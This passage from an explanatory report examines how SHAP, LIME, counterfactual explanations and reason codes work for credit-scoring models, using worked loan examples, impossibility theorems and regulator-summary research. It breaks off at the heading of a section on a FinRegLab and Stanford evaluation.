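The sum runs over every group S of inputs that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. In the version used here, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference applicant's. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always ½, so low income gets ½ × (10 − 5) + ½ × (50 − 15) = 20.

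Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing the output among the inputs meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. Firms often cite this result as a reason to prefer SHAP. But the result applies only after someone has decided what v(S) means, which includes choosing the reference applicant.

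| Reference applicant | Their risk | Low income | High debt | Gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 5% | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| High debt only | 15% | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Low income only | 10% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

All three rows use the same model, applicant and formula, and the shares in each row add up exactly. High debt has a share of zero in the middle row because the applicant and the reference applicant both have it, so it can't explain any difference between them. The lender would refuse that reference applicant too, but the average of all applicants, one of the comparisons that US rules accept, also includes people whom the lender refused.

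### Finding a change that reverses the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes the ideal counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. Finding it doesn't require dividing up the 45 points. Removing the applicant's high debt lowers the risk to 10%, and the lender approves the loan. Removing the low income instead lowers the risk only to 15%, and the lender still refuses. The counterfactual explanation is therefore that the applicant would have got the loan without the high debt.

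The comparison with a high-debt-only applicant thus gives zero points to the one sign whose removal would lead to approval. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A customer who took the attribution as advice might find a better-paid job, reapply and be refused again.

At this cut-off, the lender refuses everyone with high debt and nobody else, so income affects the score but never the decision. If the lender applied Shapley's formula to the decision, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0 and using a reference applicant with neither sign, high debt would get the whole share and income none. An explanation of a score may therefore not explain the decision based on it.

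The example has one obvious counterfactual, but decisions often have several. With a cut-off of 16%, removing either sign would be enough to change the decision, and the lender would have to choose which one to mention. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce the sufficient kind. At 16%, each change is sufficient but neither is necessary, so a customer who hears only about debt might wrongly conclude that a higher income wouldn't help.

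With ordinary numerical inputs, the software also needs a way to compare changes in different units, for example to determine whether $5,000 more income is a smaller change than another year in the same job. Programmers commonly divide each change by how much that input varies in the training data. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that this has little to do with how difficult the change would be for the applicant. With this method, a year of employment might count the same as $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at a competitor because their data differ, so the two could give the same person different advice.

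Applicants also can't change one input without affecting others. Someone who changes jobs to earn more resets their time with their current employer to zero, and may still be rejected after reaching the income the lender named. Someone who waits for a raise gains both income and length of service, so a smaller raise might be enough. Barocas and colleagues conclude that the lender needs to know how applicants' actions affect the inputs, and a credit model doesn't contain that information.

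### Fitting a straight line with LIME

LIME replaces the model with a simple formula meant to hold only near one case. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) create altered versions of the case and run the model on each. They weight each version by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so versions closer to the original count more. They then fit a linear formula to the model's outputs by weighted least squares and use its slopes as the explanation.

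The loan model has only four possible cases, so LIME can use all of them. With equal weights, the best fit is

risk = −2.5 + 20 × (low income) + 25 × (high debt)

in percentage points, where each sign counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The slopes equal the Shapley values against the reference applicant with neither sign. But the formula is wrong by 7.5 points in all four cases. It even gives a negative risk to someone with neither sign. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a linear formula can in principle produce any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Fitting the log-odds avoids this, but the slopes then no longer describe changes in probability.

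A worse problem for the applicant is that the formula gives 17.5% for low income alone, while the model gives 10%. The cut-off is 12%, so anyone who relied on the formula would wrongly expect a refusal even without the high debt.

Narrowing the neighbourhood corrects that mistake but makes another one larger. If each sign the software removes halves a version's weight, the slopes become 25 for income and 30 for debt. As the neighbourhood narrows further, they approach 35 and 40, the amounts by which this applicant's risk falls when the software removes only the low income or only the debt. The formula then correctly gives a risk of 10% without the debt and 15% without the low income, but −25% without both. The analyst can therefore report that low income adds 20 points or 35, depending on the width of the neighbourhood.

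Models with many inputs have too many possible cases to try them all, so LIME draws a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the result. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring the error of the fit and showing it to the user. In the loan example, an error of 7.5 points would be a useful warning, because the cut-off is only 2 points above the risk of someone with low income alone.

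LIME can still expose a crude fault. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem. A bank's validator could use LIME in the same way to check whether a credit model relies on a field that staff fill in only after a borrower has fallen behind.

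### Computing Shapley values for large models

Shapley's formula needs the model's output for every combination of the applicant's values and the reference applicant's. Two inputs require 4 runs of the model, 20 require about a million, and 30 require more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast for every model as the number of inputs grows.

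KernelSHAP reduces the work by turning the formula into a linear fit like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee proved that the slopes of such a fit equal the Shapley values if a version that keeps k of the applicant's n inputs has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, so the fit must match the reference applicant and the refused applicant exactly. In the loan example, the formula must therefore give 5% for neither sign and 50% for both, and the slopes must add up to 45. The two remaining cases have equal weights, and the best compromise is to miss each by 15 points, giving 25% for low income alone and 30% for high debt alone. The slopes are again 20 and 25. For a large model, the software runs only a sample of the combinations and estimates the slopes from those.

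This derivation also shows that a Shapley value does not measure the effect of removing an input. High debt has a Shapley value of 25 points, but removing it lowers the model's predicted risk by 40 points, from 50% to 10%.

KernelSHAP requires only the ability to run a model, so firms can also use it outside consumer credit. *SHARC* (Vadrevu, 2026) applied it to stressed value-at-risk, an estimate of what a portfolio could lose in a crisis, which regulators use to set capital requirements. It used the same portfolio's figure before the crisis as the reference. The paper argues that the method makes the capital figure fully auditable because the attributions add up with no remainder. This claim is too strong, since the attributions in the loan example add up against each of three different reference applicants. The paper also reports that the markets with the deepest simulated falls contributed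 most to the result, but in one war scenario the main driver was a European index that fell by 40%, although Hong Kong's fell by 45%.

TreeSHAP is a faster method for boosted trees, and *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* attributes its speed to its use of the trees' structure. A boosted model's output is a sum over its trees, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so the software can treat each tree separately. Within a tree, whether a case reaches a given final group depends only on the inputs along one path. In the earlier model of 500 trees with four comparisons per path, each path involves at most four inputs and so at most 16 combinations. For one reference applicant, that makes at most 128,000 combinations across all 8,000 final groups, however many inputs the model has.

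### Filling in the absent inputs

When the calculation leaves out an input, a single reference applicant can supply its value. SHAP software usually averages over many people instead, and there are two ways to do this. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 60 have neither low income nor high debt, 15 have only low income, 15 have only high debt and 10 have both. Their average risk is 11.75%. The analyst now needs the expected risk of an applicant when only their low income is known.

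One approach, called observational, considers only the 25 applicants with low income. Of these, 10 also have high debt, so the expected risk is 26%. The other approach, called interventional, ignores the link between income and debt. It combines low income with the debt of each of the 100 applicants in turn, 25 of whom have high debt, and gives an expected risk of 20%. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in observational terms but offered a simplification that assumes the inputs are independent, which leads to the interventional calculation.

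In this case the choice barely affects the result. Low income gets 17.6 points and high debt 20.6 under the observational approach, against 17.25 and 21 under the interventional one. The choice matters much more when inputs are strongly correlated. For example, a model might use only debt and give a risk of 50% with high debt and 10% without. Half the applicants have high debt and live in the north of a city, and the other half don't have high debt and live in the south. The average risk is 30%, so an applicant with high debt is 20 points above average. The interventional approach gives all 20 points to debt. The observational approach gives 10 points to debt and 10 to district, even though the model never uses district, because knowing either one is enough to tell that the risk is 50%.

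A validator who wants to know whether the model uses the district field should therefore choose the interventional approach. But that approach runs the model on southerners with high debt, whom the lender has never encountered. A complex model fitted to past loans may give almost any output for such a person. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) warn that a model is unreliable for combinations of inputs outside its data, and recommend treating strongly correlated inputs as a single input.

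### Describing the whole model

Validators have several other tools for global explanations. In the 2024 UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, firms most often used SHAP and measures of feature importance. Software for boosted trees has built-in importance scores, such as how often the trees use an input or how much it improves their fit. These scores don't show whether a higher value of the input raises or lowers the risk.

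To calculate permutation importance, an analyst shuffles one input's values among the applicants and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. This test can understate the importance of correlated inputs, because the model can use one in place of another. In a simulated credit-card example, Nair and colleagues found that the number of credit inquiries in the past 12 months was the second most important of ten inputs, while card inquiries in the past 24 months came last, even though the two counts overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled related inputs together, late payments, which were spread over three inputs, also turned out to be important.

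A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output when the analyst sets one input to the same value for everybody. If all 100 applicants in the loan example had high debt, their average predicted risk would be 23.75%, and if none had it, 6.25%. The difference of 17.5 percentage points doesn't match the effect for any applicant, because high debt adds 10 points for people with normal incomes and 40 for people with low ones. Drawing a separate line for each applicant would show these two effects.

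Partial dependence also relies on unrealistic combinations of inputs when the inputs are correlated. Accumulated local effects avoid most of these combinations. The analyst divides an input such as card balance into short intervals. For the people in each interval, the analyst calculates how the model's output changes when their balance moves from the lower end to the upper end, then averages the changes. Adding up the averages across intervals gives a curve. Nobody's balance moves far from its real value, so the model rarely scores an implausible combination of inputs.

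A surrogate is a simple model that an analyst trains to imitate the complex one. In the loan example, the single rule "refuse if debt is high" reproduces every decision. But it would mislead a bank that also uses the risk to set interest rates, because it treats risks of 15% and 50% alike.

### Turning attributions into reasons for refusal

US lenders have to turn a model's output into the short list of principal reasons that Regulation B requires, often using standard phrases known as reason codes. There is little public evidence of how they do it. Barocas and colleagues doubt whether firms use even the two methods in the official commentary. Nair and colleagues, who worked at Wells Fargo, proposed one detailed procedure, and the bank later applied for a patent on it.

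They first choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve. They then combine related inputs into factors that a customer would recognise, calculate each factor's Shapley value and pick the factors with the largest contributions. They work in log-odds, the scale on which analysts usually fit credit models. In the two-sign example, using log-odds changes low income's share of the gap from 44% to 42%.

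Their simulated example shows why the grouping matters. The lender refuses applicants with a risk above 25%, and one refused applicant has a risk of 86%. When each input is treated separately, the four largest contributions come from three measures of late payment and the age of the applicant's credit history. A refusal letter based on these four would give nearly the same reason three times. After grouping, late payments account for 76% of the gap and credit history for 30%, while balances offset about 5% of it.

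Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a lender can't get those group figures by adding up the values of the separate inputs. Suppose 30 points of risk arise only when a high card balance, a low card limit and a recent late payment occur together. Valued separately, each input gets 10 points, so the two card inputs total 20. If the lender instead treats the card inputs as one factor from the start, that factor and the late payment get 15 points each. Card use is therefore the leading reason if the lender adds up the separate values, but it ties with the late payment if the lender groups the card inputs first.

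Sudjianto and Burakov also measured how much the leading factor in a refusal depends on the reference applicants. They simulated credit records, fitted boosted trees and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or because the trees treated them most like the refused applicant. Switching between these two reference groups changed the leading factor for 32% of refusals. Keeping the same reference applicants but replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%. The researchers had built interactions into the data, so the 32% is not an estimate for any real lender, but it does show that an accurate model does not determine which reason comes first.

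In one case, an applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available card credit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payment was by far the largest factor. The people in the similar group had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their credit on average, and in that comparison card use was the largest factor. The applicant's credit history was more than 24 years old, yet its age was the second-largest adverse factor in the comparison with the random group, because in the simulation a long history raised the risk of people with high card use. A letter could list "length of credit history" without saying that it was too long, and most people would assume it was too short.

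*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a reference close to the approval cut-off, because the letter should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. Nair and colleagues' method permits this, but their example uses a reference applicant with a risk of 1.6%, far below the cut-off of 25%. In the two-sign model, the approved applicant nearest the cut-off has low income but not high debt. Compared with that applicant, high debt gets all 40 points, which agrees with the counterfactual.

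Changing the reference does not settle how to attribute the effects of interactions. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 units of log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units and credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule assigns 2 units each to credit history and card use, so a letter that gives two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or card use would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either one of the reasons in the letter. If the card use figure were a credit bureau mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

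Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one would fix this case but fail in another. If either of two problems triggers a penalty and both are present, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so both would appear harmless. Neither Shanklin and colleagues nor the commentary on Regulation B offers a general rule for ranking factors.

The lender must also identify which part of its process caused the refusal. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, if an applicant passes the credit-scoring stage but an employee then refuses the loan after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from that review. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the letter must give the bankruptcy as a reason. SHAP values for the score would be irrelevant in both cases, even if they were accurate.

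Barocas and colleagues argue that choosing which counterfactual to show an applicant gives lenders a power that applicants rarely notice. A lender that gives only the easiest change might conceal that the decision depended mainly on something the applicant can't alter, such as race. It could also choose a counterfactual that leads to a loan at a profitable interest rate without mentioning the changes that would have led to a cheaper loan. Offering many counterfactuals would leave the choice to the applicant, but a competitor with enough of them could reconstruct the model.

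## What mathematics proves about partial explanations

An attribution reduces a model to one number per input, so different models can produce the same attribution. This can do harm because, as several proofs show, those models may respond to changes in opposite ways. Economists have also worked out when a regulator can still rely on an incomplete explanation. Their result requires that the regulator, not the lender, choose what the explanation covers.

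### One attribution for two opposite models

Suppose two lenders each estimate default risk from a single input, the share of available card credit an applicant uses. An applicant who uses 50% applies to both lenders, and each compares this person with a reference applicant who uses 10%.

| Card credit in use | Risk at lender A | Risk at lender B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference applicant) | 12% | 12% |
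| 40% | 15% | 25% |
| 50% (this applicant) | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 25% | 15% |

At both lenders, SHAP attributes 8 points to card use, which is the whole gap between the two applicants. If the applicant pays down debt to bring card use to 40%, the estimated risk falls by 5 points at lender A and rises by 5 at lender B. The applicant cannot tell from the 8-point attribution which will happen.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that every attribution method with two common properties, completeness and linearity, has this problem. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap being explained. When a model adds up a separate effect for each input, a linear method gives each input the attribution it would get in a model of its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural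 networks that adds up the model's slopes on the path from the reference case to the applicant.

The proof generalises the table. For any behaviour near the applicant, one can build a model that depends on one input and behaves that way there. Completeness and linearity imply that the attribution equals the model's output for the applicant minus its average output for the reference group. Changing the output only for reference people far from the applicant shifts that average, and can make the attribution equal any chosen number. The model's behaviour near the applicant stays the same, so any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour.

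No rule for reading attributions therefore comes with a useful guarantee. One such rule is "if card use has a positive attribution, using less will lower the risk". It has one chance of being right on the least favourable model in which using less helps, and another on the least favourable model in which using less hurts. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1 for any such rule, the same total as for a coin toss. The rule may still be right about most of the models that lenders use, but the attribution alone does not guarantee it.

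The theorem applies only if some of the reference group lies outside the range of changes in question and the class of possible models is rich enough to include the adjusted models in the proof. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. Boosted trees fall outside the theorem's exact wording because their output changes in steps rather than slopes, but they could still reproduce both columns of the table. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because each weight is the same for every input. A lender could require that its model's estimated risk never fall as card use rises, which would rule out lender B's model. Customers would then know the direction of the effect without any attribution, though not its size.

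Validators can make a related mistake by taking an attribution of zero to mean that a feature has no effect. If the reference applicant in the table had a risk of 20%, card use would get an attribution of zero at both lenders, even though both models respond to it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect. A bank would make the same mistake if it concluded from attributions near zero that its model did not respond to postcode.

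Switching to another method with similar properties is unlikely to help, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and that attributing the output to groups of inputs can avoid the failure.

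### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question exactly and then running the model on the inputs that answer it. A lender needs only one extra run to find out whether cutting card use to 40% would lead to approval. A validator who wants to know whether an input has any effect within a range needs more runs, because the effect may appear only at some values.

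For the validator's question they give a formula. Suppose the output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the input, the range has width δ, and the validator wants to detect an effect of at least ε. After n runs at random points in the range, the chance of detecting one is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports an effect where there is none. With L = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five runs give a 92% chance. Combinations of inputs are much more expensive. For ten inputs that may change together, the researchers calculate that a chance of just over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Each extra input multiplies the work by about 2.5, so 20 inputs would take around 200 million.

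The output of boosted trees jumps, so it has no maximum rate of change, but the jumps occur only at thresholds that software can list. The earlier model of 500 trees, with four comparisons on every path, contains 7,500 comparisons. Running the model at most 7,501 times would therefore show exactly how one applicant's output changes as one input varies over its whole range. A computer can do this quickly, but an applicant has to rely on the lender to do it.

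### Irrelevant inputs with large Shapley values

Bilodeau's theorem concerns what happens when an input changes. A second group of proofs addresses whether Shapley values at least identify the inputs a decision depends on.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines an explanation of a decision as a set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, and that has no superfluous members. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

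One of their examples can be read as a lending rule. A lender judges existing customers by their payment record and new customers by their credit bureau score. It refuses an existing customer who has a poor record and a good bureau score. The bureau score is irrelevant to this decision because the lender refuses every existing customer with a poor record. If all eight combinations of the three inputs are equally common, the lender approves half of all applicants, and the Shapley values divide the drop from 0.5 to 0 among the inputs. The payment record gets −0.375, being an existing customer gets −0.25, and the bureau score gets +0.125. The bureau score gets a share because Shapley values average over every order in which the inputs can be set, including those that set the bureau score before the customer type.

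The irrelevant input in that example gets the smallest value, but Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example where an irrelevant input gets the largest. Their model has four yes/no inputs, and its output is 1 only if the first is "no" and exactly one of the other three is "yes". When all four are "no", the output is 0. Changing the first input leaves the output at 0, so that input is irrelevant. The other three are relevant, because changing any one of them makes the output 1. Yet the first input gets a Shapley value of 0.17, and each of the others gets −0.12. The first input's value is positive partly because, when the other three are unknown, a "no" on the first doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8.

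These calculations assume that inputs are yes/no and that every combination of inputs is equally common. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in models with any number of yes/no inputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) construct examples of misleading scores even in models whose output can't change abruptly. The 2026 paper also covers models that predict a number from ordinary numerical inputs.

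### Objections to the relevance results

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers several objections that defenders of SHAP could raise. One is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. This objection has some merit, because a good bureau score does raise the average applicant's chance of approval, and +0.125 correctly describes its average contribution over all the orders. But it is wrong to read that number as the score's role in this refusal. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already argued that, except in narrow settings, the game behind Shapley values does not match how people use them.

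Initial experiments on publicly available classifiers also produced misleading Shapley values, which is one reply to the objection that the examples are toys. Another is that exact Shapley values take too long to compute for most complex models, so nobody can check those models in the same way. Neither reply shows that misleading values are common in lending.

A third objection, that there are other versions of the Shapley value, has been the most productive. *The Explanation Game* (2025), which builds on the work of Huang and Marques-Silva, traces the problem to the choice of v(S), the quantity that Shapley's formula divides up, rather than to the formula itself. For example, v(S) could be 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. In the lending rule, customer status and payment record would then get ½ each and the bureau score would get 0. *Towards trustable SHAP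 scores* (2024) lists properties that v(S) needs to avoid the problem and proposes simple changes to the SHAP software that achieve some of them. Such versions are at least as hard to compute, so a bank with hundreds of inputs may not be able to calculate them exactly.

### How often the bad cases occur

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible model with four yes/no inputs except the two that always give the same answer, 65,534 in all. In 61.7% of the models, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one of the model's 16 cases. Across all cases, this happened in only about 10%, and an irrelevant input ranked first in 0.16%.

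The errors that matter most in a refusal letter are an even smaller group. A lender lists only factors that counted against the applicant, so an irrelevant input with the opposite sign would not appear. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one with the same sign in 1.1% of all cases. The letter could also omit a factor that mattered, because a relevant input got a value of exactly zero in 4.1% of cases.

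These figures are not error rates for real lenders. Most of the 65,534 models would be absurd as lending rules, like one that refuses applicants with one late payment and accepts those with two. Real models also have many more inputs, and some combinations of them are far more common than others.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case. They proved that, for models drawn at random from a family of very simple curves and for suitable reference groups, the sign of the attribution contradicts the model's local slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, including one on credit approvals. They moved each input up or down by as much as 10% of its range to find which direction raised the output and whether the input mattered much. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than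 guessing at recovering these answers. On the five tabular datasets, LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better.

The experiments give some evidence that the theorem matters in practice. But they used neural networks, while the banks in the ECB's workshops mainly use tree-based models for credit. The theorem also proves only that bad cases exist, so finding out how many deployed models resemble lender B's would require testing the kinds of models that firms use.

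### Explanations chosen by an interested party

Even accurate explanations leave lenders with choices. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that these choices make post-hoc explanations unsuitable where the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. They support this claim with legal and philosophical argument and small simulations, not a theorem.

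Developers who debug a fraud model want its explanations to reveal as much as possible. A refused applicant who suspects discrimination wants grounds for a challenge, and the lender would rather not supply any. Experts who explain themselves badly lose people's trust over time, which gives them a reason to be truthful, but most applicants ask a given lender for an explanation only once.

The lender can choose among many plausible explanations, so it doesn't need to lie. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one prediction by a boosted-tree model of income and got four markedly different results. On German Credit, a public dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. They also point out that a lender can shift an attribution by changing the reference group, as in the loan example where the attribution changed sign.

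A regulator could remove some of this freedom by prescribing a method, its settings and a reference group. But the lender would still choose the model, and explanations can differ between models. For a typical person in the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees also worked for a logistic regression. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could show that one accurate model was a less appropriate choice than another. A lender could also change its model's output for combinations of inputs that no real applicant has. Many attribution methods use such combinations, so this would change the explanations without changing any decision.

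*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit. If inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it orders every pair of inputs. For example, credit inquiries over 12 months and over 24 months carry much the same information, so two equally good models may rely on different ones. If retraining replaces one of these models with the other, the ranking must either change or be wrong about the new model. The remaining option is to leave the two inputs tied, for example by grouping them as "recent credit inquiries".

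Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the lender's explanations. The examiner can check them only by running the model, and an examiner who can run the model can test it directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on independent data. This is good advice for an examiner who suspects a specific problem. But a credit model can have hundreds of inputs, and an examiner with limited time still has to decide what to test.

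### When a regulator can rely on a summary

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) lets the regulator choose what the explanation covers, and reaches a more favourable conclusion. In the paper's model, a lender wants the most accurate predictions possible, while the regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap between ethnic groups or more caution about recessions.

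The lender's model is too complex for the regulator to understand, so the regulator sees only a summary, the weights from a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few inputs. The regulator chooses those inputs and the values the weights must have. The lender complies, but does as it likes with everything the summary leaves out. Alternatively, the regulator could ban complex models, allow only a linear formula with a few inputs, and control that formula completely.

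Each policy has a cost. Under the ban, the regulator gives up whatever a short formula cannot reproduce of the model it would ideally like. With the summary, it gives up control over the part of its disagreement with the lender that the summary fails to capture. Let R(x) be the prediction that the regulator would prefer for a borrower with inputs x, and L(x) the one that the lender would prefer. The regulator does better with a complex model and a summary exactly when

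min E[(L(x) − R(x) − b·s)²] < min E[(R(x) − b·t)²]

where s stands for the inputs in the summary, t for those in the short formula, E for the average over borrowers, and each side uses the weights b that make it smallest. In words, the disagreement must be easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal model. A ban is efficient if the disagreement is large and hard to describe, or if a short formula already comes close to that ideal.

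A ban on flexible models can create a conflict between a lender and a regulator where none existed. They may want the same prediction for each borrower but care about different groups of borrowers. A flexible model can satisfy both by predicting well for everyone, but a short formula can't, so they disagree about which group's predictions it should get right.

The choice of inputs for the summary also matters. Suppose a home-equity credit line is a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession, and the regulator worries about recessions. Half of applicants have defaulted before and 30% have a home-equity line, and both facts affect predictions equally. A summary designed to capture as much of the model as possible will report past defaults, because they vary more among applicants. The regulator and the lender already agree about past defaults, so the regulator needs to see how the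 model treats home-equity lines instead.

For this reason, Blattner and colleagues find that explainers designed to summarise average behaviour are generally inefficient. They prove that the best summary uses the inputs that best predict the disagreement, L(x) − R(x). If the regulator is concerned about a gap between groups, those are the inputs that best predict a person's group, even if they predict default poorly. A list of the ten largest SHAP values across a loan portfolio would summarise average behaviour, so a supervisor looking for discrimination could easily find no sign of it there.

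### The test on credit-bureau data

Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 US credit-bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 80% of the files, using 518 variables to predict whether each person would repay over the next two years, and tested the results on the rest. The files didn't record ethnicity, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. Each summary covered five inputs, and the simulated lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

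| Model | Approval gap between groups (points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five-input formula, lender's weights | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Five-input formula, regulator's weights | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

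The general summary mainly used signs of past trouble, such as the share of accounts on which a person had ever paid late. The targeted summary added average card limits and a measure of recent card behaviour, which were more closely related to group membership. It almost eliminated the approval gap, and the prediction error was barely higher than with the general summary.

The case against simple models is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. Blattner and colleagues write that a very simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 point, but their results table shows a reduction *to* 1.0 point, or to 1.8 if the lender sets the weights. The 1.0-point gap is close to the 0.87 points for the complex model with a general summary. The regulator's simple formula also had the smallest gap in average predictions of the five models in the table, which matters if the lender uses predictions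 to set interest rates. Its clear disadvantage is lower accuracy, as its error was 22% higher than the unconstrained model's, compared with 10% higher for the targeted summary.

Much of that disadvantage comes from the limit of five inputs. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, only 3% above the boosted trees. The targeted summary also loses accuracy, since its error of 0.1031 equals that of a logistic regression that used only a commercial credit score. The test therefore shows that a targeted summary can beat a drastic simplification, but it does not compare complex models with a scorecard of ordinary length.

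In a second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whom card issuers had recently rejected would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. General and targeted summaries both reduced the recession error of the lender's complex model from 0.178 to about 0.156, while the regulator's simple formula had an error of 0.175. The type of summary hardly mattered because the same signs of past trouble predict both ordinary defaults and recession defaults.

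These gains depend on the regulator knowing where it disagrees with the lender and getting a correct summary of the model the lender actually uses. A regulator that had not thought of ethnicity would have had no reason to choose the five inputs that nearly closed the approval gap. The analysis also assumes that the lender aims only for accuracy. A lender that wanted to preserve the gap could try to rebuild it from the 513 variables outside the summary.

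## Tests of explanation tools on models with known behaviour

The proofs show that misleading attributions exist, but not how often lenders' software produces them. To estimate that, researchers test explanation tools on models. In the strictest tests, they build the data or the model themselves, so they know which inputs matter. Nobody knows this for real credit files, so researchers instead check whether changing the inputs a tool names alters the model's output, or whether the tool gives the same explanation when run twice.

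An explanation can fail in several ways, and a test for one failure can miss the others.

| Failure | Example from a refused loan | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is unfaithful | The letter blames income, but the model ignores income | Change the income and run the model again |
| The explanation is unstable | The letter blames income today and debt tomorrow, with the same model and file | Run the explanation tool again |
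| The explanation is faithful but answers another question | The tool correctly finds the input with the largest effect, a clean payment record that helped the applicant | Compare what the tool calculates with what the user wants to know |

Software that blamed income for every refusal would be perfectly stable, but for most models it would be unfaithful.

### Planting the answer

Suppose a researcher invents 10,000 loan applicants with ten facts each, and writes a rule under which only late payments and card use affect default. The researcher trains boosted trees on these records and uses an explanation tool to find the two most important inputs. The tool passes if it returns late payments and card use, and fails if it returns any other input, such as years at the same address.

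In 2025 Alonso-Robisco and Carbó, two economists at the Bank of Spain, published a test of this kind for credit decisions. They generated datasets that resembled loan applications and set the importance of each input themselves. They then trained models, including deep neural networks, to predict default, and checked whether SHAP and permutation importance identified the inputs that mattered. SHAP did better, but the results varied considerably with the dataset and the type of model, so a bank can't assume that SHAP would also do better on its own model.

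Another difficulty with this design is that the researcher knows what drives default in the data, but the tool explains the model, which may have learned something else. If default depends only on card balance, and total debt is nearly always the same as card balance, training could easily produce a model that gives half the weight to each. An attribution of 10 points to each input would then describe the model correctly but not the rule behind the data. A tool that gave all 20 points to card balance would misdescribe the model but get full marks because it matched the rule.

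Researchers can avoid a gap between the model and the true formula by writing the model by hand as well as the data, though a model written by hand is simpler than most models a bank would need to explain. The effect of the gap will vary. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, it changed the leading reason for only about 7% of refusals.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation

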